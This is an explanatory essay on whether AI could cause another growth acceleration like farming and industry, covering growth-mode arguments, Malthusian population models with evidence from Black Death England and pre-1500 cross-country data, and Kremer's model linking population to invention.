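# Past growth accelerations and the case against unbounded growth from AI

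## The argument from past growth accelerations, and the terms it uses

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of what an economy produces. Economists measure it worldwide with gross world product, the value of everything produced in a year, which equals population times average income. For most of human history, gross world product took many lifetimes to double. Growth sped up after people began to farm, about 10,000 years ago, and far more with the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year, according to a summary by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

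Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause another such acceleration, and whether that acceleration would have a limit. The earlier accelerations seem to have had a limit, since growth rates rose and then stopped rising. Some people therefore doubt forecasts in which AI makes growth speed up indefinitely. Others conclude from the same record that growth rates could rise again.

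### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the sceptical argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The growth rate of world output has risen markedly at least twice, with farming and with industry.
2. Each time, the growth rate reached a higher level and then stopped rising.
3. It stopped rising because some input to production did not keep pace with the rest.
4. Growth driven by AI would also depend on inputs that may not keep pace.
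5. So the thing to expect from AI is a bounded acceleration, in which growth speeds up for a while and then settles or slows.

Authors rarely state this argument in full, so readers have to assemble it from the work of several writers, some of whom reject its conclusion.

The picture of history as a few jumps, each followed by a steady growth rate, comes mostly from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models two million years of world output as a succession of foraging, farming and industrial "growth modes". The idea of the lagging input comes from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which starts from the observation that for most of history, rising output increased the supply of workers, equipment and technology all at once. In the late nineteenth century, birth rates began to fall as people grew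 richer, and extra output stopped bringing extra workers. Equipment and technology kept accumulating, but they were not enough on their own to keep raising the growth rate.

The numbered list combines two sources that disagree about the farming era. In Davidson's account, growth accelerated throughout that era and levelled off only recently, so his lagging input explains only the recent levelling off. Anyone who also wants to include a plateau in the farming era has to take it from Hanson and find a separate explanation for it.

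The most current source for the claim about AI is *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the growth economist Charles Jones (2026). Jones focuses on "weak links", tasks that production cannot do without, so the slowest of them to improve limits total output. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Jones thinks it quite possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects weak links to delay the large gains. This is a milder claim than saying that weak links would cap the gains.

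### Growth rates and how they change

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Population, total output and output per person can all grow at different rates in the same century, so it matters which quantity a rate describes. Doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a given rate. It is 35 years at 2 percent a year, about 23 at 3 percent, and about 2.6 at 30 percent. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate approximates the doubling time well at low rates but less well at 30 percent, where it gives 2.3 years.

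Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. An economy of size 100 that grows at 2 percent a year reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. It grows by a larger amount each year, but its growth rate stays at 2 percent and its doubling time stays at 35 years. In everyday speech, "exponential" often means "faster and faster", which causes much confusion here.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so doubling times shorten. An economy that grows by 2 percent this year, 2.1 percent next year and 2.2 percent the year after is growing superexponentially. If the growth rate kept rising by 0.1 percentage points a year, it would take 280 years to reach 30 percent, and output would still be finite throughout that period.

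Hyperbolic growth is a more violent special case, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Suppose that output $Y$ follows

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^c$$

where $a$ is a constant. The growth rate is then $aY^{c-1}$. If $c = 1$ the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $c = 2$ the rate is proportional to size. Take an economy of size 1 that starts out growing at 1 percent a year. By the time it reaches size 2 it is growing at 2 percent, and at size 4 it is growing at 4 percent. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and the whole endless series of doublings fits inside a century. On paper, output becomes infinite in year 100.

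Any $c$ above 1 also implies infinite output at a finite date, $1/((c-1)g)$ years away when the current growth rate is $g$. Some authors, including Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, therefore use "hyperbolic" for all such cases. People have made this extrapolation from real data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts $c$ at 1.5 to 1.75, based on the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of past world output. At 1.5, an economy growing at 1 percent a year would reach infinite output in 200 years. Since no economy will do so, the equation must stop describing the world before that date, but we can't tell from the equation how long before or at what growth rate.

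"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature. Davidson uses it for growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate, and most discussions of AI follow him. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Without that condition, a world economy that halved in a disaster and recovered the loss within a year would count as explosive. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use the term for any superexponential growth. By their definition, an economy whose annual growth rate rises from 2 to 2.1 to 2.2 percent is growing explosively, even though it is far below the 30 percent threshold. Steady growth of 35 percent a year exceeds that threshold but is not superexponential.

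### What "levelled off" can mean

Hanson's work is also the main source for the usual table of eras. The figures below are rough estimates, especially the oldest.

| Era | Began, approximately | Doubling time of world output | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years (population, as a stand-in for output) | about 0.0003 percent |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 0.08 percent |
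| Industry | 200 years ago | about 15 to 30 years | about 2 to 5 percent |

The foraging figure rests on two population estimates. In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson starts from about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and ends with about 4 million people just before farming began. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings. Hanson spreads these evenly over the period, so the steadiness of foraging growth is mostly an assumption. For industry, Hanson estimates a doubling every 15 years in the same essay, while Open Philanthropy's average since 1900 gives one every 20 to 30 years.

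People who say that growth "levelled off" after each transition may mean that output stopped growing (an economy of 100 stayed at 100), that the growth rate stopped rising (output kept doubling at regular intervals), or that the growth rate fell. A fall from 5 percent to 2 percent is a large slowdown, but output still doubles every 35 years, and a larger economy can add more each year at 2 percent than a smaller one did at 5 percent.

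Total output kept rising for thousands of years after farming spread, so the claim that output stopped growing is false for farming. Income per person stayed roughly flat because the gains went into feeding more people. Whether the growth rate of total output stopped rising is harder to say. In Hanson's model, it is constant until industry takes over. In the series behind Davidson's report, world growth passes 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE and 0.3 percent around 1400, a tenfold rise within the farming era. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reviews the underlying datasets and finds most of the estimates for the period extremely unreliable. We can say little more than that growth stayed far below 1 percent a year for millennia after farming spread. It may have been constant on average or slowly rising.

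The industrial record is much better, and "levelled off" has a clear meaning there as long as one names the quantity. Output per person in the United States has grown at a stable 2 percent or so a year for 150 years, as Jones notes, so its growth rate stopped rising long ago. The growth rate of world output, however, kept rising into the twentieth century, when the rise slowed, and by AI Impacts' reading it has fallen over the last fifty years. World output itself kept growing during that time, and Open Philanthropy puts it at 74 trillion dollars in 2019, twice the figure for 2000.

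The second premise is therefore well supported for industry but doubtful for farming, so the argument may rest on one past plateau rather than two.

### How much a limit would rule out

Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to putting the sceptical argument in one place, as an objection that they consider and then mark down. They take economic growth to have accelerated by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, which is roughly thirtyfold, and they count one new bottleneck along the way, slower population growth. From that they estimate the chance of meeting another before growth accelerates by a further factor of ten. They use a version of Laplace's rule, a formula for guessing the frequency of an event from a short record, which gives

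$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + 1/1.5} = 0.4$$

or 40 percent. The whole calculation rests on a single past event, and they call the figure naive.

Their own estimate is substantially lower, partly because of what they find about particular resources. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people now use, and built-up land covers only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently, output could grow about a hundredfold before it ran into these limits. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than 18 years. Such limits would eventually stop growth, but they leave room for a period of explosive growth first.

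A weakness in the sceptical argument's conclusion is that "bounded" doesn't specify how high the bound is. If world growth rose from 3 percent to 30 percent a year and stayed there for a few decades, the acceleration would be bounded, as the argument concludes, but the world economy would double every 2.6 years. The argument has some force against growth that accelerates forever, but much less against a tenfold acceleration, unless someone can say which input will lag and how soon.

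### The opposite reading of the same history

The argument is that growth rates have risen before, each time to a far higher plateau, so we should expect them to rise again. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* makes this argument by comparing three ages. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. If the pattern holds, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and AI is the best candidate to start it.

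Hanson goes further and extrapolates the size of the jumps. By his estimates, farming populations grew some 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming one. In his *IEEE Spectrum* essay, he concludes that another jump like these would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, but the difference hardly matters for a projection this loose. Hanson says it would be foolish to count on all the patterns continuing, but also foolish to ignore them.

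Two jumps are a very small sample, whichever side cites them. Holden Karnofsky thinks a growth explosion this century is plausible, but he concedes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed. Garfinkel, who is more sceptical, thinks the evidence fits a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a long-standing acceleration, and concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion than people have supposed.

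Davidson offers a more modest version, which he calls the "ignorance story". Even if we distrust every theory of why growth sped up, we know that it did so more than once, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another increase. This seems right, but it gives no particular reason to think that AI would be the cause, and most inventions have had no such effect. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, economists who doubt the large forecasts often point out that a new technology typically raises output once, after which growth returns to its normal rate. Hanson agrees that this is true of most inventions, even writing and computers. He makes an exception for machines that could replace human labour, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while an improvement confined to one small sector could not change total income very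 much.

The two readings are partly compatible, since growth could rise again and then settle at a new rate. They differ over the input that lagged last time. If it was human labour, and machines can replace it, the old limit no longer applies. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic models of this case and find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. But on Jones's weak-links account, most of the acceleration has to wait until machines can do nearly all of the tasks that still hold the others back.

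## How better technology produced more people instead of higher incomes

Before about 1800, better technology mostly led to larger populations, and income per person changed little in the long run. Economists usually explain this with a theory that Thomas Malthus published in 1798. It assumes that people raise more surviving children when they are better off, and that each extra worker on a fixed area of land adds less output than the last. Any rise in income then makes the population grow, which leaves less land per person, until income falls back to where it started.

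### The model

Suppose that an economy's output $Y$ depends on its technology $A$, its land $X$ and its population $L$, all of whom work:

$$Y = A X^a L^{1-a}$$

The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on land. In a competitive economy it is also land's share of income, the part of output that goes to landowners as rent. Dividing output by population gives income per person:

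$$y = A\left(\frac{X}{L}\right)^a$$

Better technology raises income, and a larger population lowers it by leaving less land for each worker. If $a$ is 1/3, a 10 percent larger population reduces income by about 3 percent.

Population in turn responds to income:

$$\text{population growth rate} = \gamma \ln\left(\frac{y}{\bar{y}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the subsistence level, the income at which births balance deaths. Population grows when income is above this level and shrinks when it is below, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly population responds to the gap. Despite its name, the subsistence level can be well above what a person needs to survive. If women marry late and have few children, or if disease kills many people whatever their income, births and deaths balance at a higher income.

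Population keeps changing until $y$ equals $\bar{y}$. Setting the two equal gives the population in the long run:

$$L = X\left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/a}$$

So long-run population is proportional to $A^{1/a}$, while long-run income is $\bar{y}$ whatever the technology.

Take $a = 1/3$, and start with technology, land, population and income all equal to 1. Then let technology double once and stay there.

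| Stage | Population | Income per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after technology doubles | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Population has doubled | 2 | 1.59 | 3.17 |
| Population has doubled again | 4 | 1.26 | 5.04 |
| New long-run position | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Income doubles at first, then gradually returns to its original level as population grows eightfold ($2^3$). The effect on population is smaller where land matters more. At $a = 1/2$, which is close to several estimates for pre-industrial England, population only quadruples.

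If technology keeps improving, population keeps growing too. Income stays constant when the gain from technology, $g_A$ percent a year, equals the loss from crowding, which is $a$ times the population growth rate $g_L$. Rearranging gives

$$g_L = \frac{g_A}{a}$$

With $a = 1/3$, technology that improves by 0.1 percent a year supports population growth of 0.3 percent a year. Income has to stay somewhat above subsistence for population to keep growing. How far above depends on how fast technology is improving, not on how advanced it already is. A society with ploughs and watermills would be no richer per person than one with digging sticks if both had the same subsistence level and their technology improved at the same slow rate.

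### Comparing countries before 1500

If the model is right, more productive societies should have been more densely populated but no richer. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Dense populations may also invent more, so a correlation between technology and population would not show which caused the other. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of years since farming began in each country's present territory as a stand-in for technology, because they had found that places where farming began earlier still had more advanced communications, industry and transport thousands of years later. They estimated land productivity from soil, temperature and the share of land suitable for crops, and controlled for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and differences between continents.

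Population estimates for 1500 cover 147 countries, but income estimates cover only 31. The table uses the countries that have both. It shows how much higher, in percent, population density and income were where people had farmed for 1 percent longer, or where land was 1 percent more productive.

| Year | Countries | Older farming: density | Older farming: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
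|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. Ashraf and Galor also checked whether early farming caused high density or was merely correlated with it. They predicted when farming began in each region from the number of wild plant and animal species there that people could domesticate. That number should have had little other influence on density thousands of years later. With this method, the estimated effect on density in 1500 rose from 1.39 to 2.08 percent in the 96 countries with the necessary data. They had too little data to repeat this check for income.

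The evidence on income has other weaknesses. The 1500 estimate for land productivity is precise enough to make an income effect much above 0.1 percent unlikely, but the margin of error for the age of farming extends to about 0.4 percent. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had filled gaps in the record by assuming that people before industry lived near subsistence, the test would only reproduce that assumption. Ashraf and Galor note that Maddison denied doing so, and they repeated the analysis with different weights on the countries. The estimated effects of early farming on income were then somewhat larger, between 0.12 and 0.29 percent, but still not significant at the 5 percent level. But reweighting could not remove an assumption that affected all the figures. We can be fairly confident that productive societies became denser, but less confident that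 they became no richer.

### English wages after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 is closer to an experiment, because it killed many people but left the land and most knowledge of how to farm it intact. Estimates of the deaths range from about a third of the population to more than 60 percent. In the model, the survivors' incomes should jump, and then incomes should fall as the population recovers.

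English records broadly show this. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares England's population with the real (price-adjusted) wages of unskilled building workers. Between 1300 and 1450, a period of repeated plagues, the population halved and real wages rose substantially. Between 1450 and 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, population and wages were both almost exactly what they had been in 1300. If technology had improved much by then, the same number of people would have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600.

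They also used the plague to estimate $a$, the loss of income from crowding. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. Wages rose about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in population. At that rate, halving the population would raise wages by about 62 percent.

Day wages rose by 161 percent between the 1270s and the 1440s, far more than this calculation predicts. Part of the gap may be because labourers worked many fewer days a year after the plague, as the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate. Using their figures, Bouscasse and colleagues find that real incomes rose by 70 percent over the same period.

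A long dispute about English living standards also centres on the number of working days. Gregory Clark, whose wage series Bouscasse and colleagues use, estimated national income from day wages, assuming that people worked the same number of days each year. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017) reject the results for agriculture as historically unrealistic and build their own estimates from what the economy produced. Income per person grows slowly from 1270 onwards in their series, whereas wages rise steeply and then fall back. Claridge (2023), in *It's not just about the money*, adds that the evidence for a wage rise after the plague can depend too much on certain kinds of workers and on inconsistent calculations.

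Researchers agree more on the direction of the change than on its size. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022), a survey of research on Europe as a whole, reports that wages and income per person rose after the plague but stayed higher only in some parts of the continent. The simple model explains why the gains disappeared elsewhere, but where they lasted, something else must have changed, such as the age at which people married or the pace of technological progress.

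### How slowly income returned to its old level

The model works only if births or deaths respond to income. Poor people marry later and have fewer children, which Malthus called the preventive check, and they die sooner, which he called the positive check. *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (Deseau, 2023) collects earlier estimates of both responses for England and takes the median of each. By these medians, a 10 percent rise in income eventually raised births by about 2.1 percent, including the effect of more marriages, and survival by about 1 percent.

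Evidence from other countries is similar for births and more mixed for deaths. Pfister and Fertig (2020), in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, find a stable preventive check in Germany from 1730 to 1870: when real wages rose by 10 percent, births rose by 2 to 3.5 percent. They find no long-term link between wages and the death rate in the eighteenth century. The economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf used good and bad harvests in different Swedish counties between 1816 and 1856 to isolate the effect of income. He found that a 10 percent rise in income raised fertility by 1 percent and marriages by 1.6 percent, and lowered mortality by 0.9 percent.

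These responses determine how quickly an economy returns to its old income after a shock. In Deseau's model, the share of the gap that closes in each generation is roughly $a$ times the sum of the responses. With $a = 0.5$ and English responses that add up to 0.31, this is about 0.155, or 15.5 percent per generation. Half the gap then closes in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.155} \approx 4.5 \text{ generations}$$

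or 112 years, if a generation lasts 25 years. Economists call this time the half-life. An English family whose income rose by a fifth because of a plague could expect its great-grandchildren still to have more than half of that gain.

Other estimates of the half-life for England are mostly as long or longer. Bouscasse and colleagues get 116 years if they allow for changes in days worked and 354 years if they don't. Two earlier studies that they cite put it at 107 and 431 years. Deseau (2024), the published version of Deseau's work, covers nine European economies between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. Its half-lives range from 20 years in Sweden to about 230 in England. Jakob Madsen and colleagues found much faster adjustment across 17 countries, with half-lives of 11 to 29 years. Deseau points out that they filled gaps in their data by interpolation, while he used the figures as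 they appear in the original sources.

England, the country with the best records, therefore seems to have had one of the weakest Malthusian responses. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the estimated effect of income on population growth is so small that it could be zero if working days are held constant. The effect is clearly positive only if working days are allowed to vary.

### How Malthusian was the past?

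Critics point out that incomes differed a good deal between pre-industrial societies, and that some places prospered for centuries. Both facts contradict the crudest version of the theory, sometimes called the iron law of wages, in which everyone is always close to starvation. They are consistent with the model above, though for different reasons.

Two societies with the same technology can settle at different incomes if they differ in $\bar{y}$, the income at which births balance deaths. Hygiene, violence, contraception and marriage customs all affect $\bar{y}$. Better hygiene, for example, would make people poorer in the long run by letting more of them live, while deadlier diseases would make the survivors richer. The model rules out only a lasting gain in income from a one-time improvement in technology or land.

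Long periods of prosperity, such as those in ancient Rome, Song China or the Dutch golden age, can come from sustained technological progress. Since population responds slowly, income can rise well above subsistence before extra births use up each year's gains. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate how far. In a steady state, the logarithm of the wage exceeds its level without progress by

$$\frac{g_A}{a\gamma}$$

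where $g_A$ and $\gamma$ are both per decade. They use $a = 0.49$ and $\gamma = 0.09$ for pre-industrial England. Productivity growth of 3 percent a decade, about 0.3 percent a year, then gives 0.68, which means that wages eventually double. At 6 percent a decade they quadruple. If progress stops, wages fall back, but this takes centuries.

This weak response of population to income could keep incomes low for thousands of years because technology improved so slowly. World population grew by about 0.6 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, according to the estimates that Bouscasse and colleagues cite. If people everywhere responded to income as the English did, at $\gamma = 0.09$, an income only about 7 percent above subsistence would have been enough to produce that growth. At their lower estimate of $\gamma = 0.03$, income would have needed to be about 22 percent above subsistence.

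The weak response makes the theory harder to test, however. If incomes can stay high for centuries before they fall, few episodes of prosperity could refute it. Few declines would clearly confirm it either, because a return to old wages over 300 years might have causes unrelated to population, such as war or worse government. The English data support a slow Malthusian pull on incomes but do not prove it.

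The cross-country results give broader support to the claim that better technology produced more people instead of higher incomes, because they compare societies that had thousands of years to adjust. An income gain with a half-life of one or two centuries would almost entirely disappear in that time. So the model describes income reasonably well over millennia, but it is a poor guide to changes within one lifetime or even several. It also depends on richer people having more surviving children, a link that reversed in the late nineteenth century.

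### A limit on income, but not on total output

In the worked example, doubling technology makes total output eight times as large but leaves income per person where it began. With a fixed population, output would only have doubled. Population growth raises output further, but it also cancels the gain in income per person. With steady technological progress, total output grows at the same rate as population, $g_A/a$, which is faster than technology grows.

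Because land was fixed, total output would stop growing if technology stopped improving and population reached its long-run level. But the model sets no limit on how long technology can keep improving or how fast total output can grow. If technology improved twice as fast, population and total output would eventually grow twice as fast too, as long as people could still have children fast enough.

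The Malthusian era gives only limited support to the sceptical argument about AI, which says that growth stops speeding up when some input fails to keep pace. Land was such an input and it kept incomes down, but it does not by itself explain why the growth rate of total output would level off. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes a model by the economist Ronald Lee in which growth can accelerate despite fixed natural resources and Malthusian population growth, because a larger population improves technology faster. Roodman also fits a simpler statistical model to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE and finds that growth tended to speed up as the economy became larger, though the early estimates are too uncertain to show whether this happened steadily.

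## How a larger population produced more ideas and faster growth

The Malthusian model explains how better technology affected population, but it takes technological progress as given. To explain why growth sped up, economists add the effect of population on technology. If everyone has some chance of inventing something useful, a larger population invents more, and better technology then supports a still larger population. This population feedback can make growth accelerate even on a fixed area of land. It depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once.

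### Why ideas differ from land and tools

Economists call a field or a plough a rival good because only one farmer can use it at a time. An idea such as crop rotation is non-rival, because one farmer's use of it leaves it just as available to everyone else. Romer (1990) based a theory of growth on this property in *Endogenous Technological Change*.

A patent or encryption can keep people from using a non-rival design, even though their use would not leave less of it for others. Skills are rival because a person who can add can only be in one place at a time. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, whereas copying a design takes very little effort compared with creating it.

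Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also spends twice as long on the design and gets a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories produce three times as much storage as the first did alone. So doubling every input, including research, more than doubles output.

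The same logic applies to a whole population. Suppose one person in a million makes a useful invention each year. A population of 1 million then gains one invention a year, and a population of 10 million gains ten. Each person in the larger population can use all ten, because knowledge, unlike land, does not have to be divided among more people.

### From Kuznets to Kremer

Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, reasoned that if a fixed share of people are gifted, a larger population has more gifted people. He expected knowledge to grow more than proportionally with the number of people producing it, because discoveries in one field help research in others and creative people benefit from contact with each other, as in large cities. His argument assumes that the children added by population growth get as much education and equipment as earlier generations did. He called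 the argument venturesome, and he had no measure of the stock of knowledge to test it with.

The economist Ester Boserup proposed a different mechanism in 1965. She argued that people adopt new farming methods when their numbers outgrow what the old methods can feed, so technology advances in response to need rather than because there are more inventors. Ronald Lee's 1988 model of accelerating growth combined this idea with Malthus's.

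Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, kept Lee's loop but returned to Kuznets's account of how population affects technology. He argued that if need drove invention, people should have tried less hard to invent as they got richer, yet income and the pace of invention rose together. Romer's work on the non-rivalry of ideas gave him a reason to expect a larger population to produce more inventions, even if each person was no more inventive than before.

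### How the feedback makes growth accelerate

Kremer's simplest model adds one equation to the Malthusian ones. Suppose that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

$$g_A = qL$$

Here $q$ measures how inventive each person is. In a Malthusian economy, population grows at the rate $g_A/a$, where $a$ is land's share of income. The growth rate of population is therefore $qL/a$. Multiplying this rate by the size of the population gives the number of people added each year:

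$$\frac{dL}{dt} = kL^2, \qquad k = \frac{q}{a}$$

To solve this equation, it helps to look at $1/L$, which falls by the same amount, $k$, every year. It must therefore reach zero at some date $T$, and before then

$$L = \frac{1}{k(T-t)}$$

Population doubles whenever the time left until $T$ halves. A population of 100 million growing by 0.1 percent a year is 1,000 years from $T$, because its growth rate is $1/(T-t)$.

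| Years from the start | Population | Growth rate per year | Years until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 0.1 percent | 500 |
| 500 | 200 million | 0.2 percent | 250 |
| 750 | 400 million | 0.4 percent | 125 |
| 875 | 800 million | 0.8 percent | 62.5 |
| 937.5 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 percent | 31.3 |
| 968.8 | 3.2 billion | 3.2 percent | 15.6 |

The tenth doubling would take about a year and bring the population to 102 billion. People cannot have children that fast, so the formula must fail before $T$, and at $T$ it requires dividing by zero. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to past population estimates and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the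 Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020).

In Kremer's fuller model, population growth has a limit, so income per person rises once technology improves too fast for population to keep up. Kremer assumes, based on studies of modern birth rates, that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. Population growth then slows, which is why the simple equation no longer applies.

The prediction that population and technology become infinite at a finite date also depends on the exact form of the equation. In Lee's model, which Roodman describes, doubling the population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology instead of doubling it. Growth still accelerates, but population and technology remain finite at every date.

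### If ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it already is. Measurements of modern research suggest that this is too optimistic. Kremer therefore also uses a more general equation from Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = qL^{\psi}A^{\varphi}$$

The exponent $\varphi$ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects invention. When $\varphi = 1$, the model reduces to the simple one. When $\varphi$ is below 1, a given population achieves a smaller percentage improvement as knowledge accumulates, and in this sense ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\psi$ (psi) measures the effect of population size. It is 1 if twice as many people invent twice as much, lower if they duplicate each other's work, and higher if they help each other, as Kuznets expected.

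In the Malthusian long run, technology is proportional to $L^a$, because population is proportional to $A^{1/a}$. Substituting this into the equation shows how population growth depends on population:

$$g_L \propto L^{\psi - a(1-\varphi)}$$

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires $\psi > a(1-\varphi)$. Growth is exponential if the exponent is zero and slows down if it is negative. The table shows examples with $\psi = 1$ and $a = 1/3$.

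| $\varphi$ | Technology growth from a fixed population, after technology doubles | Population growth is proportional to | Each doubling of population takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | $L$ | 0.5 times as long as the last |
| 0 | one half | $L^{2/3}$ | 0.63 times as long |
| −1 | one quarter | $L^{1/3}$ | 0.79 times as long |
| −2 | one eighth | a constant | equally long |
| −3 | one sixteenth | $L^{-1/3}$ | 1.26 times as long |

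Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration. When land's share is a third, doubling technology eventually makes the population eight times as large, so progress would have to become eight times as hard to cancel the effect of the extra inventors. This margin is smaller when land's share is larger or inventors duplicate each other's work. At $a = 1/2$, population only quadruples, and acceleration stops at $\varphi = -1$. If $\psi$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1/3, acceleration stops at $\varphi = -0.5$.

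These results depend on population responding to technology. If $\varphi$ is below 1 and population instead grows at a fixed rate $n$, the growth rate of technology settles at $\psi n/(1-\varphi)$, or falls towards zero if population is constant. So the same value of $\varphi$ can produce accelerating growth in a Malthusian economy and steady growth in a modern one.

Kremer uses this contrast to estimate both exponents. He assumes that productivity now grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, and that population growth was roughly proportional to population in the past. With $a = 1/3$, this gives $\varphi = 0.4$ and $\psi = 1.2$. The estimate is only as accurate as these round numbers, but it shows that one equation could describe both periods.

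### Five regions cut off from each other

Accelerating population growth doesn't by itself show that more people caused more invention. If $a = 1/3$, $\psi = 0$ and $\varphi = 4$, population has no effect on technology, but population still grows at a rate proportional to its size, because knowledge alone speeds up the growth of knowledge. Kremer rejected this explanation for the modern period because doubling the level of technology would have made technology grow eight times as fast, and no such jump occurred after the Second World War. For earlier periods, he needed to compare populations of different sizes that could not learn from each other.

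The end of the last ice age provided such a comparison. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas began to cover the land bridges that had connected the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. The people of these regions then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors, so their technology should have advanced faster.

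| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced, with ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Foraging, with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Foraging, without any of those tools |
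| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | The last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120. (The area of Flinders Island comes from Kremer's text. His own table has a figure ten times as large, which would not change the ranking.)

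Kremer also used his simple model to predict population densities, assuming that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre and choosing $k$ to match the Old World in 1500. The model then gives 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, both close to the estimates. Australia has more than 100 times as much land as Tasmania, but both populations were so small that the feedback barely affected either.

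The model does worse for the Americas, where it predicts a density of 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate. The prediction rises to about 0.2 if the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million and if sub-Saharan Africa, which had little contact with the rest of the Old World, is treated as a separate region. Matching the Old World also requires a feedback about six times as strong as the one Kremer estimates from world population data. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

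### Geography and the Tasmanian evidence

Five regions are a very small sample, and larger regions may have had other advantages. For example, they tend to contain more kinds of plants and animals, including the domesticable species that Ashraf and Galor used to predict when farming began. Any advantage that increases with land area could produce the same ranking, and the odds of 1 in 24 are evidence only against pure chance.

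This objection applies less to the comparison between Australia and Tasmania. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly good climate, yet Tasmanians had simpler tools. Kremer relies here on Jared Diamond's *Discover* magazine article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, which puts Tasmania's population at roughly 5,000 when Europeans found the island in 1642.

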